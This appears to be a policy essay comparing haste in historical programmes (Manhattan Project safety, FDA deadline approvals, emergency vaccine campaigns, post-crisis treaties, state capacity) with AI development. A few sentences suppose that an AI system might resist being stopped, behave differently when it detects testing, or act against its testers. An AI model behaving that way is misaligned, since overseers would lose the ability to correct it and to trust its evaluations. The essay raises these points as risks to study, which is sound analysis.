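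Disasters have also happened in calm times. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after being infected from a university laboratory. In 1984 an accident at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people after the plant's owners had cut spending on safety. In 1986 a civilian reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a safety test, and about 30 people died within months. Soviet officials had known of a dangerous flaw in the reactor's design and had not properly explained it to the operators, so Chernobyl is better evidence against secrecy than against haste.

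The Manhattan Project's workplace safety record also fits poorly with a simple theory of corner-cutting. The Nuclear Museum reports 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries between January 1943 and June 1945, and the project claimed that its rate was about 62% below that of private industry. Wellerstein (2015), in *How to die at Los Alamos*, notes that about half of the project's roughly 500,000 workers were in construction, and that most accidents involved ordinary hazards such as heavy machinery and ditches.

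The American atomic programme had more deaths per year during the war than afterwards. *Operational accidents and radiation exposure experience* counts 321 deaths between 1943 and 1975. Excluding the 62 wartime deaths leaves about 9 a year, compared with about 25 a year during the war. These totals don't show whether each worker was in more danger, because the wartime project employed an unusually large number of builders.

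Caution sometimes saved time. DuPont, the chemical company that built Hanford, gave the first large reactor room for about a third more fuel than the physicists had asked for. Soon after it started in 1944, the reactor shut down because one of its waste products was absorbing neutrons. Operators solved the problem by adding fuel in the extra space, which avoided a long rebuild.

The Manhattan Project was careful about dangers that could delay the bomb, such as injured workers and a failed reactor. It was much less careful about the ranchers downwind, whose illnesses would not delay the work and whose questions might reveal the secret. Managers at Mayak, the Soviet plutonium plant, also neglected the people living nearby, but they sacrificed their own workers as well. A hurried AI developer might similarly spend heavily on making a system reliable while neglecting risks that fall mainly on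 other people or appear only after the deadline.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Martin and Halina argue in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that physicists had done the hard science before the project began, that it had a precise technical goal, and that one government gathered most of the experts. They add that nobody else had spent so much on one project, and that its workers were terrified of Hitler. The point about money, made in about 2019, is out of date, because AI companies together now spend more every year than the project's total cost of about $30 billion in today's terms.

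In one respect, haste may be more dangerous in AI development than it was in the atomic bomb project. Physicists at Los Alamos could calculate whether the atmosphere would burn because they understood how hot gases gain and lose energy. AI developers have no theory for predicting whether a new system will follow human intentions. They have to build it and test it, and a hurried project has little time for testing.

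AI accidents also differ in kind from weapons accidents. Fallout spreads widely but weakens with distance and time, whereas software can be copied in seconds, and an AI system that acted against its developers might resist attempts to stop it. On the other hand, a fault in an AI system often first appears as a small failure that engineers can study and correct. None of the four weapons accidents involved a loss of control in the sense that matters for AI, so they are evidence about carelessness and concealment rather than about how likely such a loss is.

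The greatest difference between these programmes and AI is that private companies develop AI for commercial use. Windscale's reactors had no customers, and Britain closed both for good after the fire. A company that withdraws a widely used AI system loses income and disrupts everyone who depends on it. Commercial competition also continues when there is no crisis. Martin and Halina think a better comparison is the electrical grid, which private companies built piecemeal and governments regulated later.

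Commercial use also has a safety advantage. Millions of customers, independent researchers and journalists can find and report faults that a secret laboratory might miss or hide, and courts can make a company pay for some of the harm. Ranchers in New Mexico and doctors in Sverdlovsk had no such help. But a government could remove this advantage by moving AI development into secret military sites, which would make the nuclear comparison fit much better. A severe international crisis is one of the most likely reasons for such a move.

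## Measured effects of deadlines and emergencies on medical safety

Researchers have counted how often hurried decisions about medicines turn out well, which nobody has done for hurried weapons programmes. Drug regulators review dozens of new products a year under the same rules, but they finish some reviews in more of a hurry than others. Doctors and companies report harm to patients for years afterwards, so researchers can compare hurried and unhurried decisions by the same organisation. The comparison is not an experiment, because drugs are not assigned to hurried reviews at random. The pressure also usually comes from a calendar deadline, which is much milder than the pressure of a war.

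### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge those companies fees, which paid for more staff. In return, the FDA had to finish nine in ten reviews by a deadline. The deadline for most new drugs was 12 months, reduced to 10 in 1997. For "priority" drugs, which treat serious conditions or improve on existing treatments, it was six months. The FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars if it missed its targets.

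The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA made its decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) covers 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For priority drugs with a six-month deadline, the approval rate in the sixth month was about eight times the rate in the fourth and twelve times the rate in the eighth. Priority drugs from before 1992 show no such peak. For other drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the deadline did.

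It is harder to establish whether the hurried decisions were worse. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds that a company later withdrew the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the near-deadline drugs. The odds of a new boxed warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label, were 4.4 times as high. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. For rare events, a ratio of odds is close to a ratio of probabilities.)

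FDA economists found errors in the data and disputed the result. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five boxed warnings but replied that the FDA's own records had missed many. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected figures showed severe safety problems in 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, up from 14% and 3%. The gap remained, but it amounts to only about nine drugs, so a dispute over a handful of warnings matters a great deal. About 13 near-deadline drugs had problems, compared with the four or five expected at the other drugs' rate.

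Carpenter and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2012 with 337 drugs. The odds of withdrawal were 6.9 times as high, and the odds of a boxed warning were 3.3 times as high. The standard errors imply 95% ranges of roughly 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals and 1.2 to 8.7 for boxed warnings, so the true effect could be modest or very large.

Reviewers might approve the easy drugs early and take until the deadline to decide on the doubtful ones, which would produce the same pattern without any carelessness. The 2012 analysis adjusted for the disease, the company's experience and the drug's novelty, but it could not measure the reviewers' doubts. However, the comparison group also included drugs approved after the deadline, whose reviews took even longer. If difficulty were the whole explanation, those drugs should also have had many problems.

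FDA staff later reached the opposite conclusion. Schick, Miller and colleagues followed 219 drugs until July 2016 and found no link between the timing of approval and later safety problems (*Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, 2017). The team included the head of the agency's drug-safety surveillance office (Mezher, *FDA Officials*, 2017). The FDA had an interest in this result, but it had good internal records and several more years of follow-up. Only 11 of the drugs were withdrawn and 30 received new boxed warnings, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect. It also left out drugs submitted in the first five years of the deadlines, when the agency was still adapting to them. The link between deadlines and safety problems is therefore plausible but unsettled.

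Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar pattern where there was no official deadline. Regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia approve far more drugs in December than in any other month, apparently to finish pending work before the new year. In the United States and the European Union, drugs approved in December have about 20% more reported adverse effects. The excess is larger in years when more approvals are made in December, as we would expect if haste is the cause. The timing of companies' applications does not seem to explain the pattern, because American drugs merely due for a decision in December were no more dangerous than others.

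Reports of adverse effects are a crude measure, because doctors report only some cases and a reported death may have had another cause. Cohen and colleagues use them to estimate that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but say they cannot tell whether the haste was harmful overall. A slower review leaves some patients without a treatment that would have helped them.

Much of the harm may come from the last steps of a review, when officials settle the dose and the warnings. A good drug can hurt people if its label omits a dangerous interaction with another medicine. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained that they had to rush to finalise labels. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before a committee of outside advisers.

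A deadline is less harmful when officials are free to miss it. In 2025 the Trump administration promised FDA decisions on selected drugs within one or two months under a new programme. Reuters reported in January 2026 that agency scientists had delayed two of these reviews, one by two weeks and the other by more than a month, over safety and efficacy concerns that included the death of a patient.

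### Three emergency vaccines

Emergency vaccination campaigns are closer to the pressure of a war than drug deadlines are, because many people can die if a vaccine is late, whereas an agency that misses a drug deadline loses money and is embarrassed. The United States ran three such campaigns with very different results.

| Campaign | Vaccinations | Main harm found |
|---|---|---|
| Polio, 1955 (one manufacturer's vaccine) | About 380,000 doses | 10 deaths, and 164 to 200 people paralysed |
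| Swine flu, 1976 | About 45 million people | Roughly 450 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse |
| Covid-19, from December 2020 | About 270 million people by 2023 | Usually mild heart inflammation, in about 1 in 10,000 older teenage boys after a second dose of one vaccine; nine deaths by early 2022 from clots linked to another |

Polio killed more than 3,000 Americans in 1952. Manufacturers made Jonas Salk's vaccine by growing live poliovirus and then killing it with formaldehyde. Its field trial included 1.8 million Americans, according to Juhl, a pharmacy professor. On April 12, 1955, the trial's organisers announced that the vaccine worked, and the government licensed it the same day.

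The charity that ran the trial took great care to ensure that its two vaccine manufacturers could consistently make safe batches, as Salk's son Peter recalled in Pittwire, a University of Pittsburgh news site. The charity had no such control over commercial production, and the new manufacturers did not have to show the same consistency. Regulators could not check every batch and relied on the companies' tests. Some batches from Cutter Laboratories in California passed the required tests with live virus still in them.

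Haste was not the only cause. Treanor (2006) points out in *The Cutter Incident*, a review of a book about the disaster, that the manufacturers did not completely understand the process for killing the virus. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that Swedish researchers had presented evidence that Salk's process was ineffective, but Salk did not make the changes they proposed.

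Cutter recalled its vaccine on April 27. Accounts agree on the ten deaths but differ on the number of milder cases. Gavi's *The Cutter Incident by Paul Offit* gives 220,000, while USC Scalar's *The Cutter Incident* gives 40,000 cases of polio in all. According to AAI's *Polio Vaccine* (2026), the surgeon general paused all polio vaccination on May 8 while investigators looked for the cause. The campaign resumed within weeks under stricter rules, and by 1957 American polio cases had fallen about 90% from their 1952 peak.

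Even with this disaster, the polio campaign did far more good than harm, and a long delay would have left children unprotected during the summer polio season. But officials could have avoided both a dangerous launch and a long delay by letting the two experienced manufacturers start while the others proved they could make safe batches, though less vaccine would have been available at first.

In 1976 officials misjudged the threat of a flu pandemic. A soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died in February of a flu strain that resembled the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic. On March 24 President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country before winter. Officials kept the usual checks, including manufacturers' tests of the vaccine on several thousand volunteers. When insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, Congress made the government responsible for injury claims.

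Vaccination began on October 1 and stopped in mid-December because some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome. Later research put the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated. A trial with 5,000 volunteers would have produced an average of 0.05 extra cases, so even a slower trial of that size would almost certainly have missed the problem. Doctors noticed it only because they were monitoring tens of millions of people.

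The pandemic never came, and by summer nobody had found the virus spreading beyond Fort Dix, but officials kept to the March plan. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the campaign for the government in 1978, criticised them for deciding more than they had to at the start. Officials could have ordered the vaccine in March and stored it until there were signs of an outbreak. This would have protected people a little later in a real pandemic but harmed nobody in a false alarm. As with the missile gap, the programme continued after the reason for it had gone.

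Operation Warp Speed began in May 2020, when Covid-19 was killing more than a thousand Americans a day. Developing a vaccine usually takes years, partly because companies wait for each stage to succeed before they pay for the next. The government committed more than $10 billion so that companies could build production lines and make doses while trials were running. If a vaccine failed, the companies would throw the doses away and taxpayers would bear most of the loss.

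The first two Covid-19 vaccines still went through trials with about 30,000 and 44,000 volunteers. The FDA wanted safety data on half of the volunteers for at least two months after their final dose. The White House resisted because this made it almost impossible to authorise a vaccine before the November 2020 election, but the FDA published the rule in October. Nine manufacturers had publicly promised not to rush, which made it harder for politicians to overrule the agency. The FDA authorised the first vaccine on December 11.

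Covid-19 vaccines were developed quickly partly because of money, but also because scientists had studied related viruses and the new vaccine technology for years. The trials finished quickly because so many volunteers were catching Covid-19. The FDA also accepted less follow-up than it normally wants for a full licence. When the first six cases of a rare clotting disorder appeared among nearly 7 million recipients of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, officials paused its use for ten days.

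During Operation Warp Speed, *To Boldly Remember Where We Have Already Been* (Moir, 2020) used the Cutter disaster to show what can happen when companies rush to mass-produce a vaccine. A similar failure followed at a factory in Baltimore, where workers contaminated up to 15 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine with material from another vaccine. Quality tests caught the mistake, and the FDA had not yet cleared the factory to supply the public, so none of those doses reached patients.

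The FDA had been less careful in March 2020, when it authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had praised, for some hospital patients with Covid-19 on weak evidence. It withdrew the authorisation in June after a large trial found no benefit. Legal independence alone did not prevent the mistake. For vaccines, the agency also had a published standard that manufacturers supported, so any weakening of it would have been obvious.

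### Skipping steps and running them in parallel

Suppose, with invented numbers, that testing a vaccine takes ten months and building a factory takes eight. Doing one after the other takes 18 months. Doing both at once takes ten months and leaves the test unchanged, but if the vaccine has a 50% chance of failing, on average half the money spent on the factory will be wasted. Another way to finish in ten months is to cut the test to two months and build the factory afterwards. This wastes less money but leaves people with a vaccine that nobody has tested properly.

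Operation Warp Speed saved time mostly by starting steps at the same time, which does not guarantee safety. Cutter had also been preparing its vaccine before it was licensed. The difference in 2021 was that somebody checked the contaminated doses and had the power to keep them from the public.

When the government pays for a factory in advance, the company also loses less by admitting that its product failed a test. A company that has spent its own money has a reason to dispute the result. Officials may still want to justify the government's spending, so the person who decides whether the product is safe should not also be responsible for delivering it on time.

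A crisis can therefore help or harm safety. It can lead a legislature to spend billions on work that may be wasted, which is the safer way to speed up, or lead a president to pressure a regulator. Both happened in 2020. A government with little money or few experts is less able to use the safer method and may find it easier to skip checks.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers could run some safety work in parallel. A government could pay for outside testers, secure data centres and research on controlling AI before knowing which would be needed. Several teams could then examine a new system at the same time. Others could prepare the equipment to run it, having agreed not to use that equipment if the tests went badly.

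Testers cannot finish examining an AI system while developers are still training it, and some faults appear only after months of use. The vaccine trials had the same limit, since more money could not shorten the two months of follow-up. A government that wanted to speed up AI development safely would have to identify the steps that cannot be shortened and reserve enough time for them.

An untested AI model is also more dangerous to keep than an untested vaccine. Vaccine doses in a warehouse harm nobody, so a manufacturer can make millions of them before the regulator decides. A trained AI model can cause harm before its release if thieves steal it, if its developer relies on it for important work inside the company, or if it acts against its testers' intentions. A final check before release would come too late to prevent these harms, so developers would need checks during training as well.

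Medicine also has an agreed way to find out whether a vaccine works. Researchers give it to some volunteers and a placebo to others, then compare how many fall ill. AI developers have tests for particular abilities and failures, but no agreed test for whether a system will follow human intentions in untried situations. An AI system may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Experts would therefore disagree about what the safety standard should be, which would make it harder for an AI regulator than for a vaccine regulator to defend one against an impatient president.

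American drug companies need the FDA's permission to sell a new drug, but American AI developers can release a new model without a regulator's permission. Haste shortened only the last steps of the FDA's review, but it could lead an AI company to skip review altogether, so the effect might be larger than in the drug studies. It might also be smaller, because developers can correct many faults in an AI system within days, while doctors cannot remove a drug once they have injected it.

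Society could also recover from the medical errors, though the people who died or lost the use of their limbs could not. Live virus from Cutter's vaccine spread to relatives and neighbours, but doctors already knew how polio spread, and withdrawing the vaccine removed the source. Developers could similarly withdraw an AI system that gave dangerous medical advice, but they could not rely on being able to withdraw one after losing control of it.

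## When past crises produced international cooperation

In 1963, less than a year after nearly going to war over Cuba, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons. If crises regularly had this effect, a tense world might be better prepared for advanced AI than a calm one. In ordinary years, a leader who wants a treaty has to overrule generals and scientists who want to keep developing the weapon, and few voters care. A near-disaster gives the leader a strong reason to act and public support for acting. It can also show each side that the other was frightened. In a stag hunt, where each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, that knowledge could be enough to get both to hold back.

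### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and both governments prepared for war. After about two weeks Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Letters between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive, so Khrushchev had his acceptance read out on Moscow radio.

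The first agreement, signed on June 20, 1963, dealt with that delay by setting up the hotline, a direct link for written messages between Washington and Moscow. *Hot Line Agreements*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, records similar proposals from before the crisis, an American one in April 1962 and a Soviet one in July. But the Soviet proposal was part of a plan for complete disarmament, and Moscow would not adopt it separately. In December, after the crisis, the United States argued that the two sides could agree on the link by itself. The crisis had made the link seem worth having even without a disarmament agreement. The two governments later used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973.

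The second agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, had a longer history. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests in 1954. Duck of Minerva's *Reframing the Cuban Missile Crisis in (Postcolonial) Time and Space* (2022) describes how countries without nuclear weapons kept up the pressure through the 1950s. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing and began talks in Geneva. They disagreed mainly about inspections. Instruments in other countries could detect an explosion in the air, but an underground test could look like an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies and later wrote that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

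Two earlier crises damaged the test ban talks. The National Security Archive (2003) recounts that by the spring of 1960 the negotiators had settled most of a treaty and left two questions for a summit in Paris. On May 1 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the chance of a deal disappeared. In September 1961, during a confrontation over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed. Together they tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

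The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* shows that the United States and Britain offered a ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and underwater in August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis. In July 1963 Soviet negotiators accepted that draft with two exceptions. The Americans gave up one disputed clause, the Soviets accepted the other, and the negotiators finished in ten days. This record does not support the Foreign Service Journal's (2020) claim that the crisis gave the "first impetus" towards true nuclear arms control.

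The crisis did change what the leaders wanted. As it ended, Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that "as we step back from danger", they might together make real progress. Progress was still slow. In December Khrushchev offered to accept two or three inspections a year, believing the American negotiator had asked for only two to four. The negotiator insisted he had said eight to ten, and no interpreter had been present. Khrushchev continued to reject the limited ban until late spring, when secret letters and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy improved relations.

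Kennedy and Khrushchev also wanted a test ban for reasons that had little to do with the Cuban missile crisis. China was close to building a bomb, and Kennedy hoped a treaty would isolate it. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China too, and he feared that West Germany would get nuclear weapons. They might have agreed to some treaty even without the crisis. The crisis most likely made both leaders impatient enough to drop the ban on underground tests, which they could not agree how to verify.

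That choice limited what the treaty achieved. The treaty did end a serious harm. A 2001 government study tentatively linked fallout from the 1950s tests to more than 11,000 American deaths. But the US military chiefs accepted the treaty only on condition that testing continue underground, which it did for three decades (Arms Control Association, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). France and China never signed the treaty.

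Later talks produced the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Soviet leaders also concluded that they had backed down over Cuba because they were weaker, and by about 1970 they had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The crisis therefore contributed to both arms control and an arms build-up. Not Even Past, a history magazine at the University of Texas, suggests that the war in Ukraine could lead to a similar easing of tensions. A year into that war, Russia suspended its participation in the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

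### Chernobyl

The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours when the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986. *Deadly Meltdown* (Greenwald, 1986) reported that the first alarm abroad came two days later from a Swedish nuclear plant, where technicians noticed unusual readings. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation and got no answer. Ukrinform's *Chornobyl* says that Soviet television broadcast a 14-second statement that evening, only after Sweden threatened to take the matter to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

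At first the accident made relations worse. Soviet officials accused the West of creating "hysteria" to divide the Soviet Union from other countries, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets*. But they also invited the head of the IAEA to Moscow. On May 21 the agency's board ordered work on two treaties. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on July 21 and agreed on both texts by August 15, as the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records. Governments adopted the treaties on September 26, five months after the accident, and the notification treaty came into force a month later. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

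The negotiators could work so fast because much of the text already existed. The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) set out how a country should report an accident, and the agency had published guidelines on emergency help a year earlier. Its officials had circulated model agreements as early as 1967, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1986). All of these were voluntary. Governments had gone almost twenty years without turning them into a worldwide treaty, so Chernobyl probably prompted them to do it.

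The treaties also required little of countries. The first requires a country to tell others "forthwith" about an accident that could spread significant radiation across a border, and to say when, where and how it happened. For some accidents, including those involving nuclear weapons, notification is voluntary. The second treaty sets up a way to ask for help, but each country decides whether to give any. Neither provides for inspectors or penalties. Countries did not adopt a treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants themselves until 1994.

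The Soviet Union did not become fully open either. Its specialists gave detailed presentations in Vienna in 1986, but they put most of the blame on the reactor's operators. In 1992 the IAEA's advisers gave much more weight to the faulty design. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that researchers traced to the southern Urals, the region that includes the Mayak nuclear complex. Russia denied that there had been an accident. The levels abroad were too low to hurt anyone, so the treaty may not have applied, but the episode shows that a government can still easily stay silent.

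### Smallpox

The superpowers sometimes cooperated without a scare to prompt them. In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox, which was still killing around two million people a year in the 1960s. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine. The United States supplied money and specialists, and an American doctor, Donald Henderson, ran the main campaign from 1967. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977.

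Smallpox eradication was a convenient project for the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate on. Vaccinating a village in India gave neither country a military advantage, and health workers could measure progress by counting cases. Both countries had eliminated the disease at home but still had to vaccinate their own people against imported cases, so eradicating it worldwide would save them both money.

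Cooperation on smallpox did not extend to related subjects. Ken Alibek, the former Soviet official who explained the Sverdlovsk leak, said that the Soviet military was producing smallpox as a weapon in the same period. The campaign also took nine years to get from Zhdanov's proposal to a properly funded programme, while the Chernobyl treaties took five months. If AI develops quickly, calm cooperation of this kind might arrive too late.

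### The Baruch Plan and Covid-19

Fear was also widespread in 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but it did not lead to an agreement. That June, Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan to the United Nations for international control of atomic energy. A new authority would have owned or managed every dangerous operation, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. This would have made cheating easier to spot, because any such plant outside the authority's control would have been illegal, whatever its owner said it was for.

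Baruch added two conditions to an earlier draft by American officials and scientists. Countries that broke the rules would be sure to be punished, and no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. It also insisted on keeping the veto.

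Either order would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own atomic work while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet order, the United States would have given up its bombs before it could check that nobody else was building them. The United States also tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

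Better terms might not have saved the plan. Stalin had already begun a crash programme to build a bomb and was unlikely to accept foreign managers in Soviet factories on any terms. The plan's failure is therefore stronger evidence that fear isn't enough to produce cooperation than that the veto clause was a fatal mistake.

When Covid-19 began to spread in 2020, governments already had the World Health Organization (WHO) and rules for dealing with a pandemic. The International Health Regulations, revised in 2005 after the SARS outbreak, require countries to report a possible international health emergency within 24 hours. But Chinese officials silenced doctors in Wuhan and held back the new virus's genetic sequence until a group of scientists published it without permission. President Trump stopped American payments to the WHO in April, at the height of the first wave. The UN Security Council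 took until July to pass its first resolution on the pandemic, largely because the United States and China were arguing over whether to mention the WHO. Dozens of governments restricted exports of medical supplies. Covax, a programme to share vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered less than half that number.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists cooperated better than governments did, and rich countries developed vaccines very quickly. But vaccines were scarce, so a dose that went to one country could not go to another. The US and Chinese governments could also each gain politically at home by blaming the other. In May 2025 WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement without the United States, which was leaving the organisation. They postponed the hardest part, which was deciding how countries would share virus samples and the vaccines made from them.

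### Evidence from many wars and disasters

Anyone can choose cases to suit an argument, so studies that collect many cases are useful. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) found 19 studies of people exposed to war violence and reanalysed the data from 16. People with more exposure scored 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of cooperation than similar people with less. This small effect would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

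Exposure to violence increased cooperation much more towards people's own group than towards outsiders. In studies using games in which players divided real money with a partner, it raised generosity and cooperation towards the player's own group by about 0.25 standard deviations, and towards outsiders by only 0.04, which could easily be chance. In one experiment in Sierra Leone, victims of violence were less selfish than others towards people from their own village, but not towards people from a distant one. In a study of young footballers there, those who had seen more violence were more generous to teammates and also received more yellow and red cards. Only four sets of results covered behaviour towards outsiders, so Bauer and colleagues called this pattern somewhat speculative.

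*Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence* (Barceló, 2025) combined 172 studies from more than 50 countries. People exposed to violence joined more social groups, but they were not reliably more trusting, altruistic or likely to vote. They were consistently more hostile to their former enemies and more attached to their own side. *Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?*, a study of Turkish conscripts, likewise found that armed conflict did little to increase cooperation but increased opposition to peaceful ways of ending conflicts.

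These studies measure ordinary people, often years after a civil war, and governments may behave differently. Still, the studies suggest that a war between the United States and China would strengthen cooperation within each country, and perhaps within each alliance, while making agreement between the two countries harder. Kennedy and Khrushchev reached their agreements after a crisis that stopped short of war, so their success is weak evidence of what rivals would do after fighting one.

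Research on "disaster diplomacy" examines whether disasters such as earthquakes and floods bring enemies together. E-International Relations' *Does Disaster Diplomacy Improve Inter-State Relations?* summarises the main finding, from Ilan Kelman's 2012 book, that disasters do not create new peace efforts but can speed up existing ones for a few weeks or months. When earthquakes struck Turkey and Greece in 1999, each country sent rescuers to the other and relations improved, but their foreign ministers had begun talks before the first earthquake.

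Starting talks before a disaster does not guarantee peace after it. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 hit two places with long-running rebellions. In Aceh, Indonesia, the government and the rebels had been arranging talks before the tsunami, and they made peace within eight months of it. Sri Lanka had had a ceasefire since 2002, but the two sides quarrelled over who would control the aid and were back at war by 2006. Kelman's co-author writes in New Security Beat that even reviews of many studies reach different conclusions about how disasters affect conflict.

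### Conditions for an agreement

The table compares the international cases.

| Case | Did both sides face the danger? | What existed beforehand | How others could check compliance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Yes | Proposals from both sides | Use the line | Agreed in 8 months |
| Test ban | Yes | A full draft | Detect tests from abroad | Agreed in 9 months, without underground tests |
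| Chernobyl treaties | Yes | Voluntary guidelines | Measure radiation abroad | Adopted in 5 months |
| Smallpox | Yes, through imported cases | The WHO | Count cases | Eradicated |
| Baruch Plan | Not equally, since only one side had the bomb | A new UN commission | Put foreign managers and inspectors in every country | Failed |
| Covid-19 | Yes | The WHO and a duty to report | Rely largely on each government's information | Weak |

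Countries seem to need a shared danger to agree quickly, but Covid-19 shows that a shared danger is not always enough, even with an international organisation already in place. The successful agreements were also narrow, in that none required a government to let foreigners search its territory, and outsiders could detect at least the most serious violations on their own.

Who is in charge after a crisis probably also matters. The Cuban missile crisis frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and both stayed in office long enough to act on that fear. Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964. In 1946, the people who knew most about atomic bombing were the survivors in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they had no part in the negotiations over the Baruch Plan. There are too few cases to separate the effect of this condition from the effects of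 the others.

By these standards, a duty to report AI accidents is a realistic goal, and so is an emergency channel like the one American and Chinese officials discussed in 2026. A limit on what AI developers may train is closer to the underground test ban, because other countries can see a large data centre from space but not what its computers are doing. One side would have to admit inspectors, or both would have to accept some uncertainty. Experts could draft the agreements in advance, while tension is low. Players in RAND's exercise about rogue AI agents likewise wanted a channel to Beijing set up beforehand.

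### Crises that end in catastrophe

The historical record makes crises look better at producing cooperation than they are. Treaties followed the Cuban missile crisis, but there would have been none if it had ended in nuclear war. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even.

A crisis that leads to cooperation can still raise the total risk of war, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year, and a crisis frightens governments into agreements that halve it. Over 40 years, the agreements cut the risk from 33% to 18%. But if the crisis itself has a one-in-three chance of ending in war, the total risk is about 45%, compared with 33% without the crisis. The crisis lowers the total risk only if its own chance of ending in war is below about 18%. Halving the yearly risk is also a generous estimate of what a hotline and a partial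 test ban would achieve.

Chernobyl was terrible for the people near it, but it had almost no chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe, so this calculation is far more favourable to it. An AI accident that did limited harm and could clearly have happened in either country would be similar to Chernobyl. A confrontation over Taiwan would be closer to the Cuban missile crisis.

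## State capacity and the ability to oversee AI

Treaties and domestic rules on AI both depend on state capacity, a government's ability to carry out what it decides. A treaty on AI accidents, for example, would achieve little if a government that signed it employed nobody who could tell a serious accident from a minor fault. Researchers have measured state capacity and tested whether states with more of it suffer less in disasters. Nobody has run the same test for AI, so the evidence comes from earthquakes, floods and Covid-19.

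### Measuring state capacity

Brambor and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Lay of the Land* that scholars often judge state capacity by results such as vaccination rates or crime. This is the simplest method, but it has two problems. First, if a low death rate is the evidence that a state is capable, capacity can't then explain the low death rate. Second, a government with few vaccinated children may have chosen to spend its money on something else.

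Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan’s Latent Dimensions*, mostly avoid such results. They look for evidence of three abilities: raising revenue, keeping control of territory, and running an administration. Their 21 indicators for 1960 to 2015 include how often a country holds a census and how experts rate its officials. They also include the share of tax revenue that comes from income tax, which is hard to collect, and the share from taxes on trade, which officials can collect at a port. Hanson and Sigman treat every indicator as an imperfect reading of one hidden quantity:

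indicator = constant + (weight × capacity) + error

A statistical model estimates the weights and each country's capacity together. Hanson and Sigman also tried models with two or three hidden quantities, but only the model with one gave consistent answers. The three abilities seem to go together. A state needs good records to collect income tax, and it needs the tax to pay its police.

Staff numbers turned out to be a poor guide to state capacity. The quality of a country's official statistics correlates strongly with the index (0.83), but the number of police officers per person barely correlates with it (0.03), perhaps because weak governments hire more police to compensate.

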